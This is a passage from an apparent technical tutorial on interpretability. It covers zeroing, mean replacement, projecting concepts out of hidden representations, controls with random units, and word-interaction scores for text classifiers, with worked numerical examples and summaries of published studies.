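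Word frequency happened to lie close to two of GloVe's axes. In general, information doesn't have to line up with the axes, because the same classifier can be written in many different coordinate systems. Suppose a classifier with weights $w = (2, 0)$ receives the vector $x = (1, 3)$, so its logit is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. Zeroing the first coordinate lowers the logit by 2, and zeroing the second changes nothing.

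Now rotate both the vector and the weights by 45 degrees:

$$x' = \left(\tfrac{-2}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad w' = \left(\tfrac{2}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{2}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The products of the coordinates are −2 and 4, so the logit is still 2. If we rotate every other input in the same way, the classifier still gives the same output for every text. But the coordinate effects are now −2 and 4, so the first coordinate seems to count against the positive class and the second seems to be the strongest evidence for it.

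*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves that, in models that pass embeddings to a prediction layer, rotating or reflecting the embeddings leaves every prediction unchanged if the weights are transformed the same way. *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the orientation of the embedding space as random on every training run. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) points out that many of the usual tests of word vectors use only inner products between vectors. Rotation preserves these products, so the tests can't identify one set of axes as correct.

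Zeroing a word's whole embedding avoids this problem, because rotation leaves a zero vector unchanged. The choice of axes matters only for experiments that zero single dimensions or random entries.

One remedy is to choose the axes deliberately. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, says that any single original dimension is unlikely to describe positive sentiment, and discusses rotating the space until the axes match meaningful concepts. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) compares three ways to find a rotation that gathers a property such as sentiment into a few dimensions without losing information. In the example above, going from $x'$ back to $x$ does this, since all the evidence ends up in the first coordinate. If a property still occupies many units, we need to remove a direction or a larger part of the space, as the next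 section describes.

Hidden units are less arbitrary targets than embedding dimensions if the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves (1, 3) unchanged but turns its rotated version, (−1.41, 2.83), into (0, 2.83), so rotating the axes would change what the network computes. Even so, a single unit can respond to several unrelated patterns.

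### Why zero need not mean "absent"

Even with the right axes, zero may be the wrong value to insert. In the earlier example, where $w = (2, 0)$ and $x = (1, 3)$, adding 5 to the first coordinate of every text's vector and giving the classifier a constant term of −10 leaves all predictions unchanged. The logit for this text is still 2 × 6 − 10 = 2. But zeroing the first coordinate now lowers the logit by 12 instead of 2.

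Replacing the coordinate with its average over many texts gives a stable answer. If the average was 0.5 before the shift, it is 5.5 afterwards, and the replacement lowers the logit by 1 in both cases. For a linear classifier, with $\mu_i$ as the average of coordinate $i$, we can split the effect of zeroing into two parts:

$$w_i x_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i) + w_i\mu_i.$$

The effect of setting a dimension to zero has two parts. The first is the effect of replacing the dimension with its mean, which depends on how the text differs from the average one. The second is the same for every text, and the choice of zero point determines it. A dimension with a large average can therefore have a large effect when set to zero, even if it never helps to tell two reviews apart.

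With mean replacement, the measured effects still depend on the choice of axes. If the average vector is (0.5, 3), the two effects are 1 and 0 before the rotation and 0.5 and 0.5 after it. The mean can also be a value the unit never takes, as when a unit is always either 0 or 10 and its mean is 5. Researchers therefore sometimes insert the unit's value from another text, or a constant chosen to do the least harm to the model's performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists these options and describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model.

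Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacements on a common scale. They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind that differed only in the fact it asserted. Suppose a unit has the value $a$ for a statement and $a'$ for its partner. Replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a.$$

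A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit its partner's value. Setting the unit to zero is a dose of 0 only if the midpoint $m$ is zero. For example, suppose the unit is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Zeroing it is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles it, and a dose of 2 for the false statement, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Averaging the results over both statements therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing the signal.

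Ahmad and colleagues also show why the change in output may understate a unit's contribution. In each of their models, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They examined 81 later units and directions that these neurons could affect, and 68 responded roughly in proportion to how much the neurons were changed. Of these, 52 were counterweights, meaning that they opposed the neurons' signal. When the signal weakens, counterweights oppose it less, which offsets part of the loss. The change in output is still the correct total effect of the intervention, but it is smaller than the neuron's own contribution.

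How much the replacement value matters depends on the question. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero, mean and partner values in a language model with 32 billion parameters. With all three, removing the neurons selected for one kind of task hurt performance on that kind more than on others. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon. Zeroing these units lowered accuracy on grammar tests by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Mean replacement also lowered accuracy more for the selected units than for random ones.

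The choice of replacement value matters most when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that three replacements agreed to within seven points when it removed the chosen components. When it kept only those components, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with values from other inputs. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean replacement gave more variable results than zeroing, so it used zeros.

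### Letting people switch off features

Some researchers switch off hidden features to repair a classifier as well as to study it. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) use people's judgments to decide which features to disable. Their classifiers were convolutional networks with 30 features, each of which scans a text for patterns of two, three or four words and keeps its strongest match. For every feature, they made a word cloud from the phrases in the training texts that activated it. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the category it suggested. If the majority's choice differed from the category the classifier's weights supported, the feature was a candidate for removal.

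Let $f$ be the list of feature values, $W$ the final table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. The edited classifier computes

$$p = \text{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)f + b\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. $Q$ consists of ones, except for a column of zeros for each disabled feature. Zero has a clear meaning here. These features pass through a ReLU, so they are never negative, and a value of zero means that no phrase matched. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then freeze the features and train the final weights again.

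They first tested whether people could judge features, using a classifier trained on just 500 restaurant reviews. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here weights both categories equally, was 0.732. Disabling the ten features that workers rated highest lowered the score to 0.676, while disabling the ten lowest-rated features raised it slightly, to 0.743. The workers' ratings therefore reflected how useful the features were.

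They then used FIND on classifiers with known faults. The gender gap in this table is the sum of two absolute differences from the overall false-positive rate, one for texts about men and one for texts about women.

| Classifier | Features disabled | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | 11.3 of 30 | Gender gap | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Abusive or not | 12 of 30 | Gender gap | 0.232 | 0.303 |
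| Christianity or atheism | 14.3 of 30 | F1 on newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Christianity or atheism | 14.3 of 30 | F1 on web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The religion classifier had learned the names of people who posted in the newsgroups, such as "Keith", which don't help it classify text from other websites. Disabling those features lowered accuracy slightly on newsgroup posts and raised it by more on text from other websites.

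The failure on abusive language comes from features that mix abuse with gender, such as one that responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible". The workers judged such features relevant and kept them. When one annotator disabled the 18 features, out of 30, that involved gender words, the gender gap fell to 0.205, but F1 dropped from 0.783 to 0.743. Premise 4 fails here because a mixed feature can only be kept or disabled as a whole, so removing the gender information also removes the information about abuse.

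FIND also did poorly on recurrent networks. On restaurant reviews, disabling the middle-ranked features hurt more than disabling the top-ranked ones. Even in the worst case, with 20 of 30 features disabled, F1 fell only from 0.799 to 0.763. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds described these features poorly, and they also see signs that the features were highly redundant. Inspecting all 768 features of BERT's final layer would take far more work than inspecting 30. Because FIND retrains the final weights, its results compare two different classifiers. The other features may have compensated for a disabled one, so a stable score doesn't show that the original classifier didn't rely on it.

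### Searching for a small set of units

Testing units one at a time misses groups that matter only together, but there are too many groups to test. A network with 1,300 hidden units has about 118 billion sets of four. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, let an optimizer search instead. If $h$ is the list of hidden values, the intervention is

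$$\hat h = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b.$$

Here a 1 in the mask $m$ marks a unit to change, and $b$ contains the new values. The search learns both so that the network scores a different word higher, such as "admires" instead of "admire". One penalty limits the number of changed units, and another discourages changes to the rest of the text. During training, the mask entries can lie between 0 and 1, which lets the optimizer improve them gradually. Afterwards each becomes exactly 0 or 1, whereas the soft word masks described earlier keep their intermediate values.

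De Cao and colleagues applied this to a recurrent language model with 1,300 hidden units. Changing 5 units at the subject of a sentence switched the verb between singular and plural in 89% of cases. In a second task, changing about 6 units switched the model's pronoun for a person with a given profession between "he" and "she" in 96% of cases.

They learned the replacement values because setting a unit to zero doesn't necessarily switch off its function. Many of the learned values for the pronoun task were −1.00 or 1.00, the most extreme values these units can produce. The result therefore shows that a few units can force a different word when they take extreme values, which is weaker than showing that the model normally relies on those units alone. The search also doesn't always choose the same units. In 25 searches that changed the units at every word, three units always appeared, while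 three others appeared in 32 to 56% of the searches. One could test how special the chosen units are by learning values for five random units and counting how often those switch the verb.

### Comparing chosen units with random ones

Zeroing enough neurons damages any network, so a loss of accuracy doesn't show that the researcher picked the right ones. The basic control is to zero random sets of the same size. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) calls this a recommended and common practice, and averages over 10 random sets. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), hidden states selected for their role in syntax failed this test, because zeroing random ones lowered accuracy almost as much. Neurons selected inside the attention and feed-forward parts of the same layers passed, with a loss of about 3% against less than 1% for random ones.

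Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, used stricter controls on a classification task. They gave audio-language models recordings or transcripts of people describing a picture, and asked whether the speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. They measured how much more often each feed-forward neuron was active for one answer than for the other, and selected the top 0.5% for each answer. They then zeroed these neurons and compared the result with zeroing 20 random sets that matched the selected set's number of neurons in each layer.

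Only 7 of the 24 selected sets passed. Four of these had large effects, shifting the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6 on average, compared with at most 0.17 for the random sets. In one model, zeroing the neurons for "healthy" reversed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers, compared with 16% for random neurons. Because the selection favors neurons with unusual activity, Zhao and colleagues also built control sets with similar activity levels. Six of the eight strongest sets also passed when compared with these controls, including all four with large effects.

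Other properties can also make neurons look special. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) draws its random neurons from the same type of component and separately tests neurons with large weights. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) controls for the size of the change. It replaces the values of neurons tied to one language with their averages over other languages, then shifts the values of random neurons by the same number of standard deviations. Shifting the random neurons did about 1% as much damage, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the result.

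The number of random sets limits how much the comparison can prove. If the chosen neurons were no different from random ones, they would still have a larger effect than all 5 random sets one time in 6, and than all 20 one time in 21. Stronger conclusions from so few sets require an assumption about how the effects of random sets vary. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, gives a reason to distrust the usual bell curve. He zeroed sets of about 7,400 neurons in a model that writes code, to test whether each set supported a particular element of Python, and compared each with 200 random sets. A few random sets did far more damage than the rest, so he compared each chosen set with the random average and counted how many did more damage. In the last checkpoint he tested, this was true for 14 of 16 elements.

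Passing these controls shows that the neurons influence the decision, but not that they distinguish one input from another. In Zhao and colleagues' four strongest sets, adding one constant to the log-odds of every recording reproduced 61 to 91% of the change, and the models ranked the speakers in nearly the same order as before. Zeroing a unit produces a constant shift when it removes the unit's average contribution, the term $w_i\mu_i$ above. High activity alone is unlikely to have caused the shift, given the results for the sets with matched activity, but those sets may feed into the decision with different weights. Setting the chosen neurons to their means instead of zero would show how much of the effect depends on the speaker.

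Zhao and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the chosen neurons' activity, which separated healthy from impaired speakers much better than the models' own answers did. Classifiers trained on random neurons did about as well. So a small set of neurons can control a model's answer even when the evidence for that answer is spread across almost the whole network.

Finally, neurons that influence one decision may influence every decision. Zhao and colleagues checked this by asking the same models for the speaker's gender. Zeroing the four strongest sets left those answers unchanged, whereas zeroing neurons selected for gender strongly affected them. A comparison with random sets shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than others, not whether they affect only one decision.

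## Removing a concept from the hidden representation

A classifier may respond to a property that no single word or unit represents. For example, names, pronouns and words such as "mother" all indicate a person's gender, and the network usually spreads this information over many units. To test whether a classifier uses such a property, researchers look for a direction in the hidden vector space that encodes the property, remove it and run the rest of the network. They can interpret the result only if the removed part encodes the property and nothing else (premise 4).

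### Projecting out a direction

The direction comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the hidden vectors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form the direction $u$. The intervention replaces the hidden vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u,$$

where $h\cdot u$ is the position of $h$ along $u$. Every text then has the same position along $u$, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. Unlike the effect of zeroing one dimension, the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes, provided that $u$ rotates with them.

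Suppose a network has only two hidden numbers. Sentiment of strength $s$ adds $s\cdot(1, 0)$ to the vector, and gender adds $g\cdot(0.6, 0.8)$, with $g$ at 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. A favourable text about a woman, with $s = 2$ and $g = 1$, has the vector (2.6, 0.8). The simplest linear probe compares the average vectors of texts about women and texts about men. If both groups are equally favourable, the averages differ only through gender, so $u$ is (0.6, 0.8). The position along $u$ is 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, and the projection gives

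$$h' = (2.6,\ 0.8) - 2.2\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.28,\ -0.96).$$

If the classifier's logit is the first number, the projection lowers it by 1.32, from 2.6 to 1.28. Gender contributed only 0.6 to the logit. The projection removes gender completely, but it also removes some sentiment because the two directions overlap. That lost sentiment accounts for the other 0.72 of the drop, more than half of the measured effect.

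Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, worked out how far any linear edit can avoid this. If the directions of two features have a cosine of $\rho$, projecting out one leaves the other with a share $1-\rho^2$ of its squared length. A slanted projection can remove one and keep the other intact, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This minimum is 1.25 for the example's cosine of 0.6 and about 7 for a cosine of 0.99. If the two features lie on the same line, no linear edit can separate them. Small networks sometimes come close to this layout. When Samanta and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct 16 features, two of the features ended up in nearly opposite directions in 5% of runs, rising to 48% when the two appeared together least often in the training data.

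### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used projection to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often predict the property from what remains. So they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out its directions, and repeats this on the result until a new probe does hardly better than guessing the most common label.

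As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94% before the edits.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
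| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries far better than guessing, which would have been right 59% of the time, yet removing the boundary information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. A network's vectors can therefore contain a property that later computation doesn't use. But the result depends on the task. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to output. With the word masked, its accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

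After the edit to remove the 12 parts of speech, BERT often put content words in place of function words, for example "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". This suggests that the edit removed the intended information. The result for syntactic role is much harder to interpret, because the edit removed 738 of 768 directions and the random control was nearly as destructive.

In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct labels for the removed property as extra input and retrained its output layer. If the edit had removed only that property, accuracy should recover. It rose above 92% for every property except syntactic role, where it reached 74%.

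INLP can remove too much even in the two-number example. A well-trained probe would predict gender from the second number alone, because sentiment doesn't affect that number. Projecting it out leaves the first number, which depends on both gender and sentiment. The next probe can partly predict gender from the first number, so INLP removes that too, leaving no information about either concept.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with INLP and two methods that change the vectors less. Mean projection removes the differences between class averages, as in the example, using one direction per class. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the vectors as little as possible. The table gives word accuracy after each edit, with the result for random directions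 in brackets.

| Method | Syntactic role | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the chosen ones in two of three cases, so those large drops are not evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection and LEACE had smaller effects, but these were larger than the effects of their random controls every time. Those controls were easier to exceed because they removed only 12 to 45 of 768 directions. So few random directions contain little of the variation between vectors, whereas the differences between word classes are probably large. A stricter control would also change the vectors by the same amount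 as the method it is compared with.

The two gentler methods give different estimates of how much syntactic role matters. Probe accuracy was 14.3% after either one, but mean projection lowered word accuracy by 14.6 points and LEACE by 7.3. Equal probe accuracy therefore does not guarantee that two edits have the same effect. LEACE also does not protect other features that share a direction with the erased one. In 30 of the small networks that Samanta and colleagues built with two features in opposite directions, erasing one feature with LEACE more than doubled the error on the other.

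### Training a model to forget

A researcher can also train the network itself to lose a concept. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, continue BERT's pre-training with two extra tasks. One is to predict the concept under study, such as gender, and the other is to predict a possible confounder, such as race. The network minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{pre-training}} + L_{\text{confounder}} - \lambda L_{\text{concept}},$$

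where each $L$ is the error on one task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting. Because of the minus sign, BERT's weights change so as to make the concept harder to predict, while the small classifier attached for that task keeps trying to predict it. The confounder's term preserves information that might otherwise disappear along with the concept. Feder and colleagues then train one classifier on ordinary BERT and another on the forgetful version. The estimated effect is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities, averaged over the test texts.

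They checked the estimates on sentences built from templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", which a classifier had to sort by mood. Changing "Sara" to "Dan" and "she" to "he" gives the same sentence about a man, so they could measure the effect of gender directly. They also varied how strongly gender or race correlated with mood in the training data.

| Concept and its link to mood in the data | Measured effect | CausaLM's estimate | Estimate with INLP |
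|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no link | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, strong link | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, no link | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, strong link | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

The estimated effect of adjectives on the sentiment of reviews was 0.385, and the measured effect of deleting them was 0.397. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates because it doesn't preserve the confounder. They also used INLP's own default classification algorithm, which may account for some of the difference.

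CausaLM's estimates are close, but they compare two separately trained classifiers. Small differences between training runs therefore count as an effect, and they can't cancel out because the measure uses absolute values. This may explain why the estimate for race with no link is three times the measured effect. The gender and race tests also compare different changes. For gender, the measured effect comes from swapping a woman for a man, while the estimate comes from removing gender information from the network. If a classifier adds 1 to the log-odds of joy for women and subtracts 1 for men, a swap changes the log-odds by 2, but removing gender changes them by only 1. Agreement in these tests therefore doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere.

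### Changing a concept's value instead of erasing it

In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) change the concept's value, which avoids the mismatch between swapping and erasing. They split a BERT vector into a small part with all the linearly readable information about the concept and a remainder with none. For gender, the small part lies along a single direction. To change the vector of a text about a woman into one for a text about a man, they keep the remainder and use a regression fitted on texts about men to predict a new small part from it. The new vector therefore stays closer to those of real texts than it would if the small part were arbitrarily set to zero.

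The method is useful when the text is hard to rewrite. Lemberger and Saillenfest applied it to a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies, which mention gender in many indirect ways. They looked at men's biographies that the classifier correctly labelled "interior designer" after the vector's gender was switched. Before the switch, it had labelled 38% of them "architect".

For template sentences, the switched vectors can be compared with the vectors of rewritten texts. When the training data linked gender to mood, rewriting the text changed the predicted probabilities by 0.225 and switching the vector changed them by 0.280. Without the link, rewriting changed them by 0.159 and switching by 0.013. Rewriting probably had the larger effect there because a new name also changes BERT's vector in other ways, and the classifier responds to those changes too. The vector edit isolates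 gender better, but it doesn't predict the effect of editing the text. On restaurant reviews that people had rewritten, changing the service from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.36 stars when the change was made in the text and by 2.02 when it was made in the vector.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared erasing with changing values more systematically. They trained separate validation probes to check each edit. An edit is complete if the probe for the target property gives the intended answer afterwards, and selective if probes for other properties give the same answers as before. For erasure, the intended answer is an equal probability for each of the property's $k$ values, and completeness is

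$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. If a probe for singular or plural gives 0.6 and 0.4 after the edit, $\delta$ is 0.1 and completeness is 0.8. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using phrases such as "the boy with the keys" followed by a masked verb. The methods had to edit the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing that of the other noun ("keys"). No method was reliable in every layer, and for each, greater completeness came with lower selectivity. Methods that changed the subject's number were far more reliable than INLP and another method that erased it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied similar scores to larger models and reports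 perfect completeness for its own editing method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The score may understate how well erasure works, though. Suppose a validation probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.95 for every erased vector. Its output no longer depends on the text, so the erasure may have worked perfectly, but $\delta$ is 0.45 and completeness is only 0.1. The probe's training data didn't include erased vectors, so its output for them need not be 0.5.

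### When a network stores a property twice

An edit can also fail because the probe and the network use different copies of the same information. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes a vector that contains a sentence's syntax twice. If the probe uses one copy and the later layers use the other, an edit guided by the probe leaves the output unchanged even though the network relies on syntax.

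They found signs of such redundancy in BERT. They used a neural network to estimate how much information the hidden vector contains about a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. The first half of the vector contained 2.2 units and the second half 2.6, but the whole vector contained only 2.7, well below the sum of 4.8. Much of the information must therefore be in both halves.

Tucker and colleagues address this by applying dropout to the probe's input during training, so that a probe that depends on one copy of the information often fails and has to learn to use the others. They then switch dropout off and edit the hidden vector in small steps until the probe's output matches a different reading of the sentence.

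They tried this on a BERT model trained to answer questions, with texts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" An earlier study with ordinary probes had found no evidence that this model used syntax. With ordinary probes at layer 2, edits towards different readings shifted the predictions by at most 2%, compared with roughly 20% when the probes used a dropout rate of 0.5.

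This could mean that the dropout probes found the copies the network uses, or only that they led to larger and more disruptive edits. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a more powerful intervention may also do more collateral damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behavior to the target property. There is some evidence of such damage here. The probes with the highest dropout rates gave worse results when the edits were strongest, and Tucker and colleagues suspect that those edits produced out-of-distribution vectors.

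But disturbance alone doesn't explain the direction of the changes. Edits towards the two readings generally moved the predictions in opposite directions, as they should if the network uses syntax. Tucker and colleagues also inserted the correct reading into sentences such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", and the model's answers to "What was green?" improved, which random damage would be unlikely to cause. The experiments are good evidence that the model responds to syntax, but the 20% doesn't reliably estimate how much it relies on syntax in ordinary sentences, because the edit changes every copy of the syntactic information that the probe can detect, possibly to values that no real sentence produces. Comparing equally large edits would show how much of the increase comes from more accurate targeting.

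### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to choose what to remove. This second network approximates a hidden vector as a sum of a few of the thousands of directions it has learned. Each direction is a latent feature with its own activation, which researchers can set to zero. If every feature represented a single concept, premise 4 would hold.

In practice, sparse autoencoder features still overlap. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, listed the 80 most active units of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the units appeared on all four lists. For sparse autoencoder features, the share was 18%.

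They then tried to remove one concept while preserving the others. Zeroing the features most active for the concept was the worst of five methods in 36 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, it lowered accuracy as much on the other classes as on the target class. Their own method reduces an activation more the more typical it is of the concept. If an activation of a certain size is four times as common with nouns as with all other classes combined, the probability that it indicates a noun is 0.8, and the method keeps 20% of it. This method was more selective and disturbed the model's general language ability least. It worked better on autoencoder features than on ordinary units in 38 of 40 comparisons, so the features help, but zeroing them still doesn't remove one concept without affecting others.

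Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, covering 13 grammatical phenomena, and selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical versions. If a feature detects errors, zeroing it should make the ungrammatical sentence more probable without changing the probability of the grammatical one, and both results should be clearer than when random features are zeroed.

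Across six models, zeroing the selected features significantly raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences in 59 of 78 combinations of model and phenomenon, but only one combination met all the criteria with statistical significance. In GPT-2, for example, zeroing 15 features raised the log-probability of sentences with an agreement error by 0.26 and that of the correct sentences by 0.23. Zeroing random features lowered both by about 0.02. The selected features therefore appear to affect how probable sentences are in general, though a researcher who had tested only ungrammatical sentences would have concluded that they detect agreement errors.

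### What a null or positive result establishes

If erasing gender leaves a classifier's predictions unchanged, the classifier can make those predictions without the erased information. Its later layers may still have used gender in another form. Linear erasure methods leave nonlinear traces of a property, and later layers can sometimes reconstruct the property from them. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The information may also survive in a part of the network that the edit did not change. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports that methods for erasing knowledge from language models mostly change the feed-forward layers rather than the token embeddings. Editing the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept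 consistently improved the erasure.

Some tests also leave the output no room to change. Tucker and colleagues tested two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found no effect of syntax, even with dropout probes. But in the main test, both models answered yes every time. In a further test, inserting the correct reading did not help the better model, which was already right 99% of the time.

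A concept is not necessarily gone when the output stops responding to it. Samanta and colleagues trained their small networks until the output was no better than chance at distinguishing inputs with one feature from inputs without it. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the probability that an input with the feature ranked above one without it from 0.51 to 0.82.

When removing a property doesn't change the classifier's output, the null result is convincing if several kinds of probes, including nonlinear ones, can't detect the property after the edit, and if the same procedure does change the output when it removes another property that the classifier is known to use. The result then supports the claim that the classifier doesn't rely on the first property at that layer for the kind of text tested.

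If the prediction changes after the edit, the removed part influenced it. To call that part "gender", the researcher also has to show that random edits of the same size have less effect and that correlated properties, such as occupation, remain intact. The researcher can also switch the value instead of removing it. If the classifier treats gender as evidence for one label, switching woman to man should move the prediction in the opposite direction from switching man to woman. General damage to the vector would more likely move both predictions in the same direction.

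## Phrases, and words whose effects depend on each other

Under Premise 3, a word's contribution to the prediction is its effect when every other word is in place. This works when each word adds its own fixed amount to the log-odds, but not when one word changes the meaning of another or when two words provide the same evidence.

### Two pairs of words

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these log-odds of a positive label to four versions of two short texts:

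| Text | Neither word | First word only | Second word only | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| "superb, wonderful" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |

Removing "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", so the leave-one-out score of "not" is 1 − (−2) = 3. Removing "bad" leaves "not", so "bad" scores 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Both words seem to raise the log-odds, and their scores add up to 4.5, although the phrase raises the log-odds by only 1. In the other text, each word scores 0.2, so neither seems to matter much, yet removing both lowers the log-odds by 2.2.

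The Shapley value averages a word's effect over the two possible orders of adding the words. "Bad" changes the log-odds by −2 if it comes first and by 1.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.25.

| Score | "not" | "bad" | "superb" | "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to an empty text | −0.5 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

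The score of 1.5 correctly describes the effect of cutting "bad" from this phrase, and −2 correctly describes the effect of "bad" by itself. The Shapley value of −0.25 lies between them, but "bad" doesn't have that effect in any setting. The Shapley value is easier to defend for "superb" and "wonderful", where it divides the 2.2 equally between two interchangeable words.

Real classifiers behave similarly. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) discusses a sentence containing "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so the word gets a negative score. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the prediction from positive to negative, and methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. A reader could wrongly conclude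 that the classifier treats "fails" as positive wherever it occurs.

### Phrase effects and interactions

A phrase effect is the change in output when all the words of a phrase disappear together. With $u(S)$ as the output when only the words in $S$ are available, and $D$ as the whole text, the effect of a phrase $P$ is

$$\Delta_P = u(D) - u(D \setminus P).$$

The interaction between words $i$ and $j$ is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for. If $T$ is the set of other words present, it equals

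$$I_{ij}(T) = u(T\cup\{i,j\}) - u(T\cup\{i\}) - u(T\cup\{j\}) + u(T).$$

The interaction is 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 3.5 for "not bad" and 2.2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1.8 for "superb, wonderful". A positive value means that the two words together make the output higher than their separate effects would, and a negative value means that they make it lower. When all other words are in place, the interaction also equals the sum of the two leave-one-out scores minus the phrase effect, which gives 4.5 − 1 for "not bad" and 0.4 − 2.2 for "superb, wonderful". An experimenter who already has the leave-one-out scores therefore needs only one more run, with both words removed, to find out whether those scores can be trusted for that pair.

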